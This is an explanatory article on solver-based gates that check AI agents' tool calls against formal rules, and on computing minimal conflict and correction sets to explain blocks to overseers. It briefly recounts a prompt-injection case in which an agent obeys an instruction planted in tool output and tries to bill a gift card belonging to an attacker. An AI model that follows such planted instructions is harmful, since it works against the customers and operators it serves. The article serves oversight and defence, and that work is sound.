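# Formal explanations of rule conflicts as an aid to overseeing AI agents

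## What is being explained when a rule check blocks or allows an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, such as ones that look up an order, change an address or issue a refund. Each action it proposes is a tool call, made up of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the amount of a payment and the account that should receive it. Organizations usually write their rules about such actions in ordinary prose and usually include them in the model's instructions, but the model may still break them. A stricter approach is to put a separate program, called a gate, between the agent and its tools. The gate checks every tool call against a formal version of the rules before the call runs, then allows or blocks it. Some gates use a solver for this check, which is a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once.

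Because the check is written in logic, a program can also compute why it blocked or allowed an action. The explanation may be a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a set of rules and facts that conflict but would no longer conflict if any one of them were removed. It may be a minimal correction subset, which is a set of constraints whose removal would resolve every conflict, with none removed unnecessarily. Or it may be an abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Such explanations could help the people who approve, review, audit or correct an agent's actions or rules, but an explanation can be logically correct without helping them.

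### From a tool call to a verdict

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) describes such a gate. Before deployment, a domain expert translates the written rules into constraints with a language model's help, and lists the variables the gate needs to check a call to each tool. The gate intercepts each call the agent proposes, and a language model fills in those variables from the conversation and the call's arguments. The gate then combines the resulting facts with the rules and the condition that the policy permits the call, and passes everything to Z3, a widely used solver.

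A set of constraints is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes every constraint true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. For example, "x is above 200" and "x is below 300" are satisfiable together because x could be 250, but adding "x is below 100" makes the set unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a set is satisfiable is called the SAT problem when every variable is either true or false. SMT, short for satisfiability modulo theories, extends the problem to numbers, dates, text and other data types, and any rule about money needs this extension. Both problems are hard in the worst case, and for some data types no algorithm can decide every instance, but solvers routinely handle formulas far larger than a shop's refund policy. Winston and colleagues' gate runs the call if the result is "satisfiable" and blocks it if the result is "unsatisfiable".

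However, "satisfiable" is a weaker verdict than "permitted", because it means only that the rules and known facts together don't exclude the call. If large refunds need a manager's approval and the gate has no information about approval, the solver can set approval to true, and the call goes through. This makes the expert's list of variables very important.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) close this gap differently. They write the rules in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof checker, and their gate evaluates the rules directly on each call without a SAT or SMT solver. The gate takes its facts from the organization's own records, so an agent cannot make a confirmation true by asserting it, and it blocks the call when data that a rule needs are missing or malformed. The verdict still depends on rules, facts and a proposed action, and an explanation of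 it describes whether and how these three fit together.

A rule check's explanation does not cover why the agent proposed the action. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an attacker has planted an instruction in a tool's output, and the agent follows it by trying to bill a price difference to the attacker's gift card. The rule check blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the customer's account. Both reasons are correct, but neither mentions the planted instruction, so an overseer needs other evidence to tell whether someone has hijacked the agent.

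A block can also be harmful, so somebody has to tell the harmful blocks from the useful ones. Winston and colleagues tested their gate on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service. Among the agent's calls that changed a record, the share that were invalid fell from about half without the gate to 29% with it, but the agent also made fewer of the correct calls.

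### A refund under four rules

Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds. A customer requested one today, and the request is still pending. In the formulas below, *pay* is true if the shop pays the refund today, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if ... then". An if-then formula is false only when its condition is true and its consequence is false.

| Label | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
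| R1 | A refund above $200 needs a manager's approval | (pay ∧ amount > 200) → approved |
| R2 | A refund must go to the original card | pay → destination = original card |
| R3 | The shop must pay a gold customer's pending refund the same day | gold → pay |
| R4 | A refund needs the customer's confirmation | pay → confirmed |
| f1 | The amount is $450 | amount = 450 |
| f2 | There is no approval | ¬approved |
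| f3 | The refund would go to a gift card | destination = gift card |
| f4 | The customer is a gold customer | gold |
| f5 | The customer has confirmed | confirmed |
| a | Pay the refund today | pay |

The shop is fictional, but R2 and R4 closely resemble rules in the retail policy of *τ²-Bench*. That policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. Of the 1,702 calls that Sankar and colleagues' gate stopped on the benchmark, 338 tried to change records without the customer's confirmation. R2 is somewhat stricter than the corresponding benchmark rule, which also accepts a gift card already in the customer's profile. *LedgerAgent* (2026) follows one of the benchmark's cases, in which a customer returns a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and wants the refund on a Mastercard, which the policy does not permit.

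The action *a* makes *pay* true. The amount exceeds 200 (f1), so R1 can hold only if *approved* is true, but f2 makes it false. No assignment satisfies all of these, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the gate blocks the refund. R2 and f3 would have produced the same verdict by themselves, since the original card and the gift card are different destinations. R4 doesn't contribute to the conflict because f5 satisfies it.

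Before the analysis, someone chooses which constraints are hard and which are soft, and that choice determines what an explanation of this block can mention. Hard constraints stay fixed during the analysis, while an explanation can name soft constraints, and the solver can give them up. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) defines a minimal unsatisfiable subset as containing only soft constraints. So if the shop's engineers make the rules soft and the facts hard, an explanation can name R1 but not the missing approval. If they do the reverse, it can name the missing approval but not R1. Soft constraints can also have weights, which determine which ones the solver prefers to keep when it cannot keep them all. *Arithmetical Optimization*, part of Microsoft's Z3 documentation, describes a command that adds a soft constraint with a default weight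 of 1. These settings don't reflect how seriously the shop takes a rule, so the engineers can make a legal duty soft just so that an explanation can name it.

### Two things that people call a rule conflict

In the first case, the customer is not a gold customer. Paying the refund breaks R1 and R2, but the agent can comply with all the rules by not paying it. We call this a breach, meaning that the action conflicts with the rules but the rules do not conflict with each other.

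With f4 back in place, R3 requires the shop to pay today, while R1 and R2 forbid it. Paying violates two rules and not paying violates one, so the shop has no compliant choice. This is a deadlock. Writers on software agents have long made a similar distinction. For example, *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) separates a goal that conflicts with a norm from two norms that an agent cannot both obey. A deadlock also resembles a moral dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines as a case where an agent must do each of two actions and can do either one, but cannot do both.

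The solver can tell a breach from a deadlock only if someone runs it twice, once with *pay* and once with ¬*pay*. The second run is satisfiable in a breach, whereas both runs are unsatisfiable in a deadlock. A gate that tests only the proposed call gets "unsatisfiable" in either case, so an overseer will naturally take the result for a breach and assume that doing nothing is safe.

How lasting a deadlock is depends on which facts are treated as fixed. The gift card is an argument of the tool call, so the agent could remove the clash between R2 and R3 by proposing the original card instead. The clash between R1 and R3 would remain until a manager approved the refund, which might take five minutes. The deadlock in this example therefore depends on the facts at the time of the check.

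Testing the rules on their own would not have revealed the conflict, because R1 to R4 can all be satisfied together. They conflict only when a gold customer's refund is large and lacks approval, would go to the wrong destination, or lacks the customer's confirmation. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, call this a situational conflict. In their example, a robot must call emergency services after a smoke alarm, but another rule blocks the call when there is a person on the floor who has not consented to it, though each rule seems sensible by itself. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), which covers rules for assistive robots and similar systems, describes a simpler case called a "vacuous conflict", in which a rule can never apply without some rule being broken. For example, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains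 within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed, while another forbids opening them within 40 minutes of a request. Flaws in rule sets seem to be common. When eight practitioners, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, wrote 233 such rules with an earlier version of the LEGOS-SLEEC tool, the analysis found 40 problems, including redundant and overly strict rules as well as conflicts.

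Deadlocks cause two further difficulties for gates. First, if the rules and facts already contradict each other, adding any action leaves them contradictory, so a gate that loaded all four rules and all five facts at every call would block even an order lookup. Winston and colleagues' gate limits this problem by filling in only the variables relevant to the tool in question. Second, a gate checks only the calls that the agent proposes. In Sankar and colleagues' design, every rule is a condition on a proposed call, so R3, which obliges the agent to make a call, does not fit naturally. If the agent never proposes the refund, the shop has broken R3 by the end of the day, and there is no gate decision to explain.

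The remedies also differ. After a breach, the agent must take another action or none, whereas a deadlock requires a person to change a fact, grant an exception or amend a rule. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes resolving conflicts before deployment by deciding which norms to keep, modify or remove.

### Who needs the explanation

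*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a survey of explanation in logic-based AI, starts from what the recipient will do with an explanation. It sorts explanations by the questions they answer: why this outcome, why not another, and how to change the system to get a better one. It also notes that a person's goals matter more than their social role. For example, one shop manager might have all of the needs below in a single week.

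Someone approving individual actions works through a queue, with perhaps a minute for each case. Winston and colleagues object to human sign-off on every call because it is slow and requires the human to know the context of each request. A gate can shorten the queue by passing on only the blocked calls, but it does not supply the context. For the refund, the manager needs to see that approval is missing, that approving will not release the money while the gift card is the destination, and that delay has a drawback under R3.

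The person who wrote the rules has little interest in this particular refund, but needs to know that R1 and R3 conflict for every gold customer whose refund exceeds $200 and has no approval by the end of the day. Kolyakov and colleagues point out that rule writers are often lawyers, ethicists or philosophers without technical training, so a list of formulas may be of little use to them.

An auditor may have to establish months later whether each verdict followed from the rules in force and the facts on record at the time. Allowed calls matter as much to the auditor as blocked ones, probably more, because a customer who wrongly received $450 is unlikely to complain.

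The customer, who is affected by the decision, has no authority over the agent but may be the only one who knows that a recorded fact is wrong. The customer can also change the refund's destination but can't do anything about a manager's approval, so an explanation that names only R1 leaves out the one thing the customer can change.

### Four tests of a usable account

An explanation of a verdict should first of all name only the rules and facts that produced it. Suppose the gate evaluated only R1, and a language model then told the customer that the gift card was the problem. R2 makes that message plausible, but the message would still misstate why the gate blocked the refund.

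An explanation should also be true to the written rules. If whoever translated R1 had typed 20 instead of 200, the gate would block a $50 refund, and its explanation could accurately describe a rule that nobody wrote. Sometimes the written policy does not determine what the formula should be. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines policies that are silent, contradictory or inconsistent at the decisive point; in one case, agents disagreed on whether upgrading the cabin first makes a flight modifiable. The written policy may also differ from what the organization requires, and *PolicyBank* (2026) bases its whole set-up on that distinction. Whoever wrote R3 very likely never meant it to force a $450 payment without approval, but an explanation can report R3 correctly and still leave that mistake in place.

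The overseer also has to understand the explanation, and a fair way to test this is to ask them to predict whether the refund would go through if the amount were $150. It would still fail because of the gift card, but an overseer who had seen only the conflict with R1 could easily answer yes.

Finally, the explanation should improve the overseer's decisions, which can be tested only by comparing decisions made with and without it. Understanding the explanation does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose a manager approved the refund by email, but the gate could not access the email. The explanation "above $200, no approval" accurately reflects both the decision and R1, and it is easy to understand, but a colleague who reads it may turn down the refund with more confidence than before.

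## How does a solver find the smallest set of rules and facts behind a block?

When the gate blocked the $450 refund, it held ten constraints: the proposed payment, four rules and five facts. The explanation "above $200, no approval" uses four of them. A solver can find such a subset by several methods. Different methods, or two runs of the same method, can return different subsets for the same block. The result is usually a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which may not be the smallest set of constraints that conflict.

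### From a verdict to an unsat core

When a solver answers "unsatisfiable", it has derived a contradiction, normally from only some of the constraints. The constraints it used form an unsat core, a subset whose members cannot all be satisfied at once. *Efficient MUS Extraction with Resolution*, by Nadel, Ryvchin and Strichman, distinguishes two approaches to extracting conflicts, one based on assumptions and one based on the solver's proof.

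In the assumption-based approach, an engineer attaches a switch to each constraint, an extra true/false variable that also names the constraint. The solver receives "if s1 then R1" instead of R1, and looks for a solution with every switch on. If there is none, it reports which switches it relied on. In the proof-based approach, the solver records its derivation and traces the contradiction back to the original constraints. *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT*, by Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski, combines the two approaches. Z3 returns the statements that its proof used, and the paper's tool adds switches so that it can turn constraints off without reloading the problem.

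The core may contain constraints that the conflict doesn't need, because a solver stops at the first contradiction it finds, even if it got there indirectly. Take the four constraints "p or q", "if q then p", "if p then q" and "not q". The first two imply p, since p follows whether p or q is true, and the last two imply "not p". This proof uses all four constraints, but "if q then p" is unnecessary. Without it, "p or q" and "not q" still imply p, and "if p then q" then implies q, which contradicts "not q".

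On 498 standard test problems, Guthmann and colleagues' minimal cores were on average 45% smaller than the cores Z3 returned by default in 2016. Even one unnecessary rule or fact can mislead an overseer. If R4 appeared in the explanation of the blocked refund, the manager might ask the customer to confirm again, which would not unblock the refund.

### What "minimal" means

Let C be the set of constraints that an explanation may name. A subset M of C is a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) if

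- M is unsatisfiable, and
- M \ {c} is satisfiable for every constraint c in M, where M \ {c} is M without c.

*Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* requires instead that every proper subset of M be satisfiable. The two definitions are equivalent because removing constraints never creates a conflict, so if M \ {c} is satisfiable, every subset of it is too. If there are hard constraints B, M ∪ B must be unsatisfiable and (M \ {c}) ∪ B must be satisfiable for every c in M. In the refund example, we treat all ten constraints as soft, and B contains only the background fact that the gift card and the original card are different destinations.

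The refund example has four MUSes:

| MUS | What an overseer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| {a, R1, f1, f2} | The $450 payment needs an approval that it doesn't have |
| {a, R2, f3} | The payment would go to a gift card |
| {R2, R3, f3, f4} | The same-day rule for gold customers collides with the destination rule |
| {R1, R3, f1, f2, f4} | The same-day rule for gold customers collides with the approval rule |

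The proposed action forces the payment, and so does R3 together with f4. R1 with f1 and f2 forbids it, and so does R2 with f3. Each MUS combines one way of forcing the payment with one way of forbidding it, so there are four. R4 and f5 appear in none of them.

A MUS without *a* also proves a deadlock, because its rules and facts conflict whatever the agent proposes. But a deadlock can also exist when the MUS includes *a*, so an overseer who sees {a, R1, f1, f2} can't tell from it whether declining the refund would comply with the rules.

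### Removing one constraint at a time

The simplest way to extract a MUS is deletion. The program removes one constraint and calls the solver on the rest. If the rest is still unsatisfiable, the conflict doesn't depend on that constraint, so the program leaves it out. If the rest is now satisfiable, the program puts the constraint back. It repeats this until it has tested each constraint once.

Here are two runs on the blocked refund that differ only in the order of testing.

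| Solver call | Run 1 tests | Is the rest satisfiable? | Run 2 tests | Is the rest satisfiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | No, drop a | R3 | No, drop R3 |
| 2 | R1 | No, drop R1 | R2 | No, drop R2 |
| 3 | R2 | Yes, keep R2 | R4 | No, drop R4 |
| 4 | R3 | Yes, keep R3 | f5 | No, drop f5 |
| 5 | R4 | No, drop R4 | f4 | No, drop f4 |
| 6 | f1 | No, drop f1 | f3 | No, drop f3 |
| 7 | f2 | No, drop f2 | f2 | Yes, keep f2 |
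| 8 | f3 | Yes, keep f3 | f1 | Yes, keep f1 |
| 9 | f4 | Yes, keep f4 | R1 | Yes, keep R1 |
| 10 | f5 | No, drop f5 | a | Yes, keep a |

Run 1 ends with {R2, R3, f3, f4} and Run 2 with {a, R1, f1, f2}. Each run takes ten solver calls. An overseer learns from Run 1 that two rules conflict and from Run 2 that an approval is missing. The two explanations share no members, although the refund, rules, facts and solver are the same.

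The order matters because most of the other constraints are still in place during an early test. When Run 1 tests *a*, R3 and f4 can still force the payment, so the program discards *a*, the action that the gate blocked. By the time Run 2 tests *a*, the program has already discarded R3 and f4. Nothing else can take the place of *a*, so the program keeps it. Constraints late in the list therefore tend to survive, even if nobody planned the order with this in mind. The list may simply follow the order in which an engineer typed the rules.

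The program needs only one pass because removing constraints can't create a conflict. If removing a constraint c makes the current set satisfiable, every subset of the remaining constraints is satisfiable too, so the program never needs to retest a constraint it has kept.

Deletion needs only a yes or no from the solver. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), which checks a language model's successive answers for consistency, uses it as a fallback for solvers that can't return a core. If the solver can return one, a program can make fewer calls by starting from that core and shrinking to the new core after each "unsatisfiable" answer. Guthmann and colleagues reduce the number of calls further with a technique called rotation. After a "satisfiable" answer, their tool changes the value of a variable in the solver's solution. If the changed solution violates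 exactly one other constraint, that constraint must also belong to the MUS, so the tool can keep it without calling the solver. Rotation cut the number of iterations by 34% on average but the running time by only about 10%, because checking the changed solutions takes time.

Starting from a core makes the choice of explanation harder to see. The final MUS must lie inside the core, and the core depends on the path the solver's search took. A new version of the solver could therefore change the explanation of a block even if the engineers didn't change their list of rules.

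### Choosing the order on purpose

*QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) lets the user set the order by ranking the constraints by importance, then looks for a conflict among those ranked highest. It works with any solver that can test a set of constraints. Junker developed it for interactive applications such as product configuration, where people want to see the constraints that matter most to them.

QuickXplain splits the ranked list in two and tests the upper half. If the upper half is already unsatisfiable, the algorithm discards the lower half after this one call and searches the upper half. Otherwise, every conflict includes at least one constraint from the lower half, so the algorithm holds the upper half fixed and searches the lower half for a minimal set that completes the conflict. It then holds only that set fixed and searches the upper half for what is still needed. Each search splits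 its list in the same way until only single constraints remain.

Suppose the shop ranks the constraints a, R1, f1, f2, f3, f4, f5, R4, R2, R3, from most to least important. QuickXplain's first call tests the top five and finds them unsatisfiable, so it discards the other five. Seven more calls reduce the top five to {a, R1, f1, f2}. Run 2 found the same MUS by testing the constraints in the reverse order, least important first. Deletion and QuickXplain always find the same MUS when one's order is the reverse of the other's.

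QuickXplain is faster than plain deletion on long lists. For n constraints and a conflict with k members, it needs at most about 2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k solver calls. With 1,000 constraints and a conflict of four, that is about 72 calls, compared with 1,000 for deletion. With ten constraints and the same size of conflict, the bound is about 19 calls, while deletion needs ten, so deletion can be faster on short lists.

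An engineer could use a different ranking for each recipient and still get a correct explanation each time. A manager's ranking might start with *a* and the approval rule, which gives {a, R1, f1, f2}. A customer's might start with *a*, R2 and f3, the part the customer can change, which gives {a, R2, f3}. A rule maintainer's might start with R1 to R4, followed by the facts and then *a*, which gives {R1, R3, f1, f2, f4}, the clash between the approval rule and the same-day rule.

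QuickXplain in effect avoids low-ranked constraints, but a high rank doesn't guarantee that a constraint will appear in the result. Suppose the shop is worried about R3 and ranks it first, followed by *a*, R2 and f3. Those four already conflict, so QuickXplain discards everything below them. It then finds that *a*, R2 and f3 conflict without R3, so it discards R3 too.

### Listing every conflict

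If the overseer can read more than one conflict, a program can look for all of them. It can test every subset of ten constraints, because there are only 1,024, but the number doubles with each added constraint. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm called MARCO that rules out most subsets without testing them.

MARCO keeps a record of the subsets whose status it doesn't yet know and repeats four steps:

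1. It picks a subset from the record.
2. It asks the solver whether this subset is satisfiable.
3. It shrinks an unsatisfiable subset to a MUS, for example by deletion. It grows a satisfiable one until no further constraint fits.
4. It strikes out every subset whose status follows from the result. Anything that contains a MUS is unsatisfiable, and anything inside a satisfiable set is satisfiable.

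The record is a logical formula with one variable per constraint, so a SAT solver can find the next untested subset or report that none is left.

For the refund, MARCO could start with all ten constraints and shrink them to {R2, R3, f3, f4}. Every later subset must leave out at least one of these four. If the next subset leaves out only R2, it is still unsatisfiable, and shrinking it in the order of Run 1 gives {R1, R3, f1, f2, f4}. After twelve rounds the record is empty. Four of the rounds produce the four MUSes, and the other eight produce satisfiable sets that would become unsatisfiable if any other constraint were added.

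MARCO outputs conflicts as it finds them, so a user can stop it early, which is useful because finding every conflict is often impractical. Liffiton and colleagues ran several algorithms for up to an hour on each of 300 unsatisfiable formulas from a 2011 solver competition, the largest of which had 16 million constraints. No algorithm found every MUS for more than 30 of them. The optimized version of MARCO still found at least two MUSes for 235 formulas and more than 100 for 137, while the best older method found at least two for only 58. On roughly 20 formulas, however, an older algorithm called CAMUS found more MUSes than MARCO, in some cases millions before MARCO had output one.

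The number of MUSes can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. No MUS contains another, so by Sperner's theorem there can be at most as many MUSes as there are ways to choose half of the constraints, which is 252 for ten constraints and about 10²⁹ for a hundred. A rule set with few real problems can still have very many MUSes. Suppose a forbidden payment depends on ten conditions, and the shop holds a record of each condition in two databases. Every choice of one record per condition gives a separate MUS, so there are 1,024 of them. They differ only in which database they cite, so an overseer who had read one would learn almost nothing from a second.

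Researchers are still speeding up enumeration. Kabir and Meel (2025), in *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes*, translate the task into answer set programming, a form of logic programming. On its own, their method didn't outperform existing enumerators on every benchmark, but combining it with them brought large gains on all benchmarks. Ijima and Yawata (2026), in *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration*, train a neural network on the conflicts found so far to predict which constraints to remove next. A conventional procedure then corrects the prediction with solver calls, so a wrong prediction can waste time but can't produce a false MUS. Their method found more MUSes than conventional methods within the same number of solver calls.

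### Finding the smallest conflict

Someone who wants a single short explanation can ask for a MUS with the fewest members, which for the refund is {a, R2, f3}. Ignatiev's downloadable program forqes computes a smallest MUS of a true/false formula. *A Branch and Bound Algorithm for Extracting Smallest Minimal Unsatisfiable Subformulas* (Liffiton, Mneimneh and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier method. An entry in a popular online encyclopedia states that no practical algorithm for this task is known, citing Liffiton and Sakallah's *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2008). That statement is wrong today, and the branch and bound method made it doubtful even in 2008.

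Forqes uses hitting-set duality, a relation between conflicts and their repairs. If removing a set of constraints makes the rest satisfiable, every MUS must contain at least one of the removed constraints, since otherwise the whole MUS would remain. Forqes collects these removed sets and repeatedly picks a smallest set of constraints that includes at least one from each. If the chosen set is satisfiable, Forqes uses it to find another removed set. If it is unsatisfiable, it is a smallest MUS, because any smaller set has no constraint in common with at least one of the removed sets and so cannot be a MUS.

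In the refund case, the search might start by finding that removing *a* and R3 ends the conflict, so every MUS contains *a* or R3. It tries {a}, which is satisfiable. Removing R1 and R2 also ends the conflict, so it tries {a, R2}, which is satisfiable too. Removing f2 and f3 does the same, so it tries {a, R2, f3}, which is unsatisfiable. Less lucky choices would take longer but lead to the same set. Brute force would also work on a problem this small, because ten constraints have only 175 non-empty subsets with up to three members.

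Niskanen, Mustonen and colleagues extended this kind of search to a richer logic that includes "for all" and "there exists" in *Computing Smallest MUSes of Quantified Boolean Formulas*. Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness in the step that computes the smallest guess in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*. Programs usually leave this step to commercial optimization software, whose rounding errors can lead to wrong answers. They cite a comparison in which exact arithmetic was about eight times slower. A rounding error wouldn't make an explanation false, because a separate solver call has confirmed that its members conflict, but a shorter explanation might exist.

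The shortest conflict, {a, R2, f3}, may not be the best one to show, because it includes neither the missing approval, which the manager could supply, nor R3, which the rule writers may need to amend.

### What the computation costs

The table lists the worst-case complexity class of each task for formulas with only true/false variables. For formulas with numbers or text, the difficulty also depends on the kind of data.

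| Task | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether n constraints can all hold | NP-complete |
| Check that a given set is a MUS | Dᵖ-complete |
| Find one MUS | In FP^NP |
| Decide whether there is a MUS with at most k members | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| List all MUSes | Up to as many MUSes as there are ways to choose half of n |

An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking a MUS means confirming that the whole set is unsatisfiable and that it becomes satisfiable when any one member is removed. Dᵖ is the class of problems that combine these two kinds of question. Kabir and Meel place the search for one MUS in FP^NP, which means that a program can do it with a moderate number of calls to a solver. Deletion, for example, needs n calls. Looking for a small MUS adds a second layer of search, because the program has to find a set that no assignment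 of values can satisfy. Niskanen and colleagues give its exact difficulty as Σ₂ᵖ, the class for such two-layer problems.

Measured times are more useful to someone building a gate, although many come from much larger problems. In Guthmann and colleagues' experiments, Z3 took about 2.5 seconds on average to produce its first core and close to 30 seconds to reduce it to a minimal one. Those runs minimized the small clauses into which a solver breaks its input. For human readers, Guthmann and colleagues recommend minimizing whole statements, so that an explanation names R1 as a unit. This needed roughly a tenth as many iterations, but 41 of 395 problems still exceeded the ten-minute limit.

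A shop's rules should be far easier, and two recent systems of more comparable size support this. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) extracts minimal cores from constraints that a language model has written, so that the model can repair them. Extraction needs at most one check per constraint, and on the problems tested it took negligible time compared with a single call to the model. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a solver-based gate for agents that trade crypto assets. The solver was never the bottleneck, although this gate checks policies and doesn't extract MUSes. An agent already waits for a language model at every step, so with a few dozen rules, computing time is a poor reason to skip minimizing the core before showing it to an overseer.

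### One reason among several

Every MUS is a true reason for the block because its members cannot all hold. Removing one MUS may still leave the refund blocked. For example, the manager may approve the payment while the gift card is still the destination. *On Finding All Minimally Unsatisfiable Subformulas* (Liffiton and Sakallah, 2005) states the general rule that a formula stays infeasible as long as it contains any MUS.

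*Representative Explanations for Over-Constrained Problems* (O'Sullivan, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a car buyer with $3,000 to spend on options. The buyer wants leather seats for $2,600 and a roof rack, a convertible top and a CD player for $500 each, but the manufacturer doesn't allow a roof rack on a convertible. There are four minimal conflicts. If the buyer sees only the conflict among the budget, the leather seats and the roof rack, giving up the roof rack seems to solve the problem, but the leather seats and the convertible top still exceed the budget. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that users need more than one explanation to avoid such mistakes.

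A gate could at least warn the overseer that other conflicts exist without listing them all. After finding a MUS, the program calls the solver once for each member, on the full set of constraints without that member. If any call returns "unsatisfiable", there is another MUS, because a conflict remains without that member. If all of them return "satisfiable", the MUS is the only one. For {a, R2, f3}, one call is enough, because the rules and facts still conflict without *a*. It can be much harder to find out whether a particular rule belongs to any conflict. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that an equivalent question is NP-complete even when each individual check is easy.

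Even a complete list can omit the deadlock if the engineers make the proposed action a hard constraint. That choice seems natural, since the overseer wants to know why the gate blocked that action. But *a* then always forces the payment, so no minimal conflict needs R3 or f4. Only {R1, f1, f2} and {R2, f3} remain, and they show the overseer that the refund breaks two rules but not that declining it breaks a third.

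The record of the decision should therefore include the testing order, the hard constraints and the solver version. An auditor who reruns the extraction on a reordered rule file might get {R2, R3, f3, f4} where the log contains {a, R1, f1, f2}, and could suspect tampering even though both are correct. The order can also hide a conflict between the shop's own rules. If the program always tests R3 first, it drops R3 whenever a conflict that doesn't involve R3 explains the block, so the people who review blocked refunds may not find out about the rule conflict for a long time.

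## How does it work out what would have to change?

Several conflicts block the refund, so a change that works has to resolve all of them. A program can look for such a change directly by computing a minimal correction subset.

### Removing just enough

Let C again be the set of constraints that an explanation may name. A subset M of C is a minimal correction subset (MCS) if

- C \ M is satisfiable, and
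- C \ (M \ {c}) is unsatisfiable for every constraint c in M.

The second condition means that putting back any one member brings back a conflict. Any hard constraints stay in place in both tests.

For the refund, {f2, f3} is an MCS. Without these two facts, the solver can set *approved* to true and the destination to the original card, which makes the payment comply with R1 and R2. Adding f2 back would make the payment violate R1 again, and adding f3 back would make it violate R2.

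Removing a constraint is a logical operation, and somebody has to translate it into something a person can do. Removing f2 means that a manager approves the refund. Removing a rule means waiving it in this case, and removing *a* means not proposing the payment. The MCS also doesn't contain the new values of the facts. The solver supplies those, and it can return any values that satisfy the remaining constraints. For the MCS {f1, f3}, it could set the amount to $200, zero or even a negative number, because no rule in the example requires a positive amount. An engineer who wants the message "reduce the refund to $200" has to ask the solver for the largest amount that satisfies them.

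Removing an MCS from C leaves a maximal satisfiable subset (MSS), which is a satisfiable set that would become unsatisfiable if any other constraint from C were added. A program that finds either the MCS or the MSS therefore has both.

### Growing a satisfiable set

*An Experimentally Efficient Method for (MSS,CoMSS) Partitioning* (Grégoire, Lagniez and Mazure, 2014) describes the simplest method, which it calls Basic Linear Search. The program starts with an empty set and goes through the constraints one at a time. It keeps a constraint if the solver finds it satisfiable together with those already kept, and otherwise sets it aside. At the end, the constraints set aside form an MCS.

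Here are two runs on the refund, with all ten constraints soft.

| Solver call | Run 1 tries | Outcome | Run 2 tries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | Keep | R1 | Keep |
| 2 | R2 | Keep | R2 | Keep |
| 3 | R3 | Keep | R3 | Keep |
| 4 | R4 | Keep | R4 | Keep |
| 5 | f1 | Keep | f1 | Keep |
| 6 | f2 | Keep | f4 | Keep |
| 7 | f3 | Keep | f5 | Keep |
| 8 | f4 | Set aside | a | Keep |
| 9 | f5 | Keep | f3 | Set aside |
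| 10 | a | Set aside | f2 | Set aside |

Run 1 takes the constraints in the order someone might type them: rules, facts, action. It ends with {a, f4}. As advice, this means cancelling the refund and removing the customer's gold status. Run 2 starts with everything the shop can't or won't change and ends with {f2, f3}, which is sensible advice. Constraints early in the list tend to be kept, so the order matters here as much as it did for MUSes.

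As with deletion, one pass is enough, here because the kept set only grows and a conflict with it can't go away later.

Basic Linear Search needs one solver call per constraint. Grégoire and colleagues' algorithm may need a number of calls that grows with the square of the number of constraints, but in their experiments it was faster than the existing methods on most problems. When the solver fails to satisfy all the constraints together, it still holds the last value it tried for each variable. In a single step, the algorithm accepts every constraint that those values satisfy, which often leaves few to examine.

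### Every repair hits every conflict

MUSes and MCSes determine each other. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, proved this for faulty devices. The soft constraints in that setting are the assumptions that each component works normally, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of these assumptions to drop so that the rest fit the observations. Reiter's example is an adding circuit with five gates, two of them exclusive-or gates. Both of the circuit's outputs are wrong, and there are three diagnoses. One is a fault in a particular exclusive-or gate alone. The other two each combine a fault in the other exclusive-or gate with a fault in one of two further gates.

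A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. Reiter's theorem states that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. Liffiton and Sakallah's *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints* states that the MCSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MUSes, and vice versa.

If a set of constraints shares a member with every MUS, removing that set leaves no MUS whole. Since every unsatisfiable set contains a MUS, the remaining constraints are satisfiable. Conversely, a set that misses some MUS can't be a repair, which is the fact Forqes relies on. So a set repairs the problem exactly when it hits every MUS, and the minimal repairs are the minimal hitting sets.

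For the other direction, take any set U of constraints. If U is satisfiable, it fits inside some MSS, so it shares no member with the MCS that the MSS leaves out. If U is unsatisfiable, it can't fit inside any MSS, so it shares a member with every MCS. The sets that share a member with every MCS are therefore the unsatisfiable ones, and the minimal ones are the MUSes.

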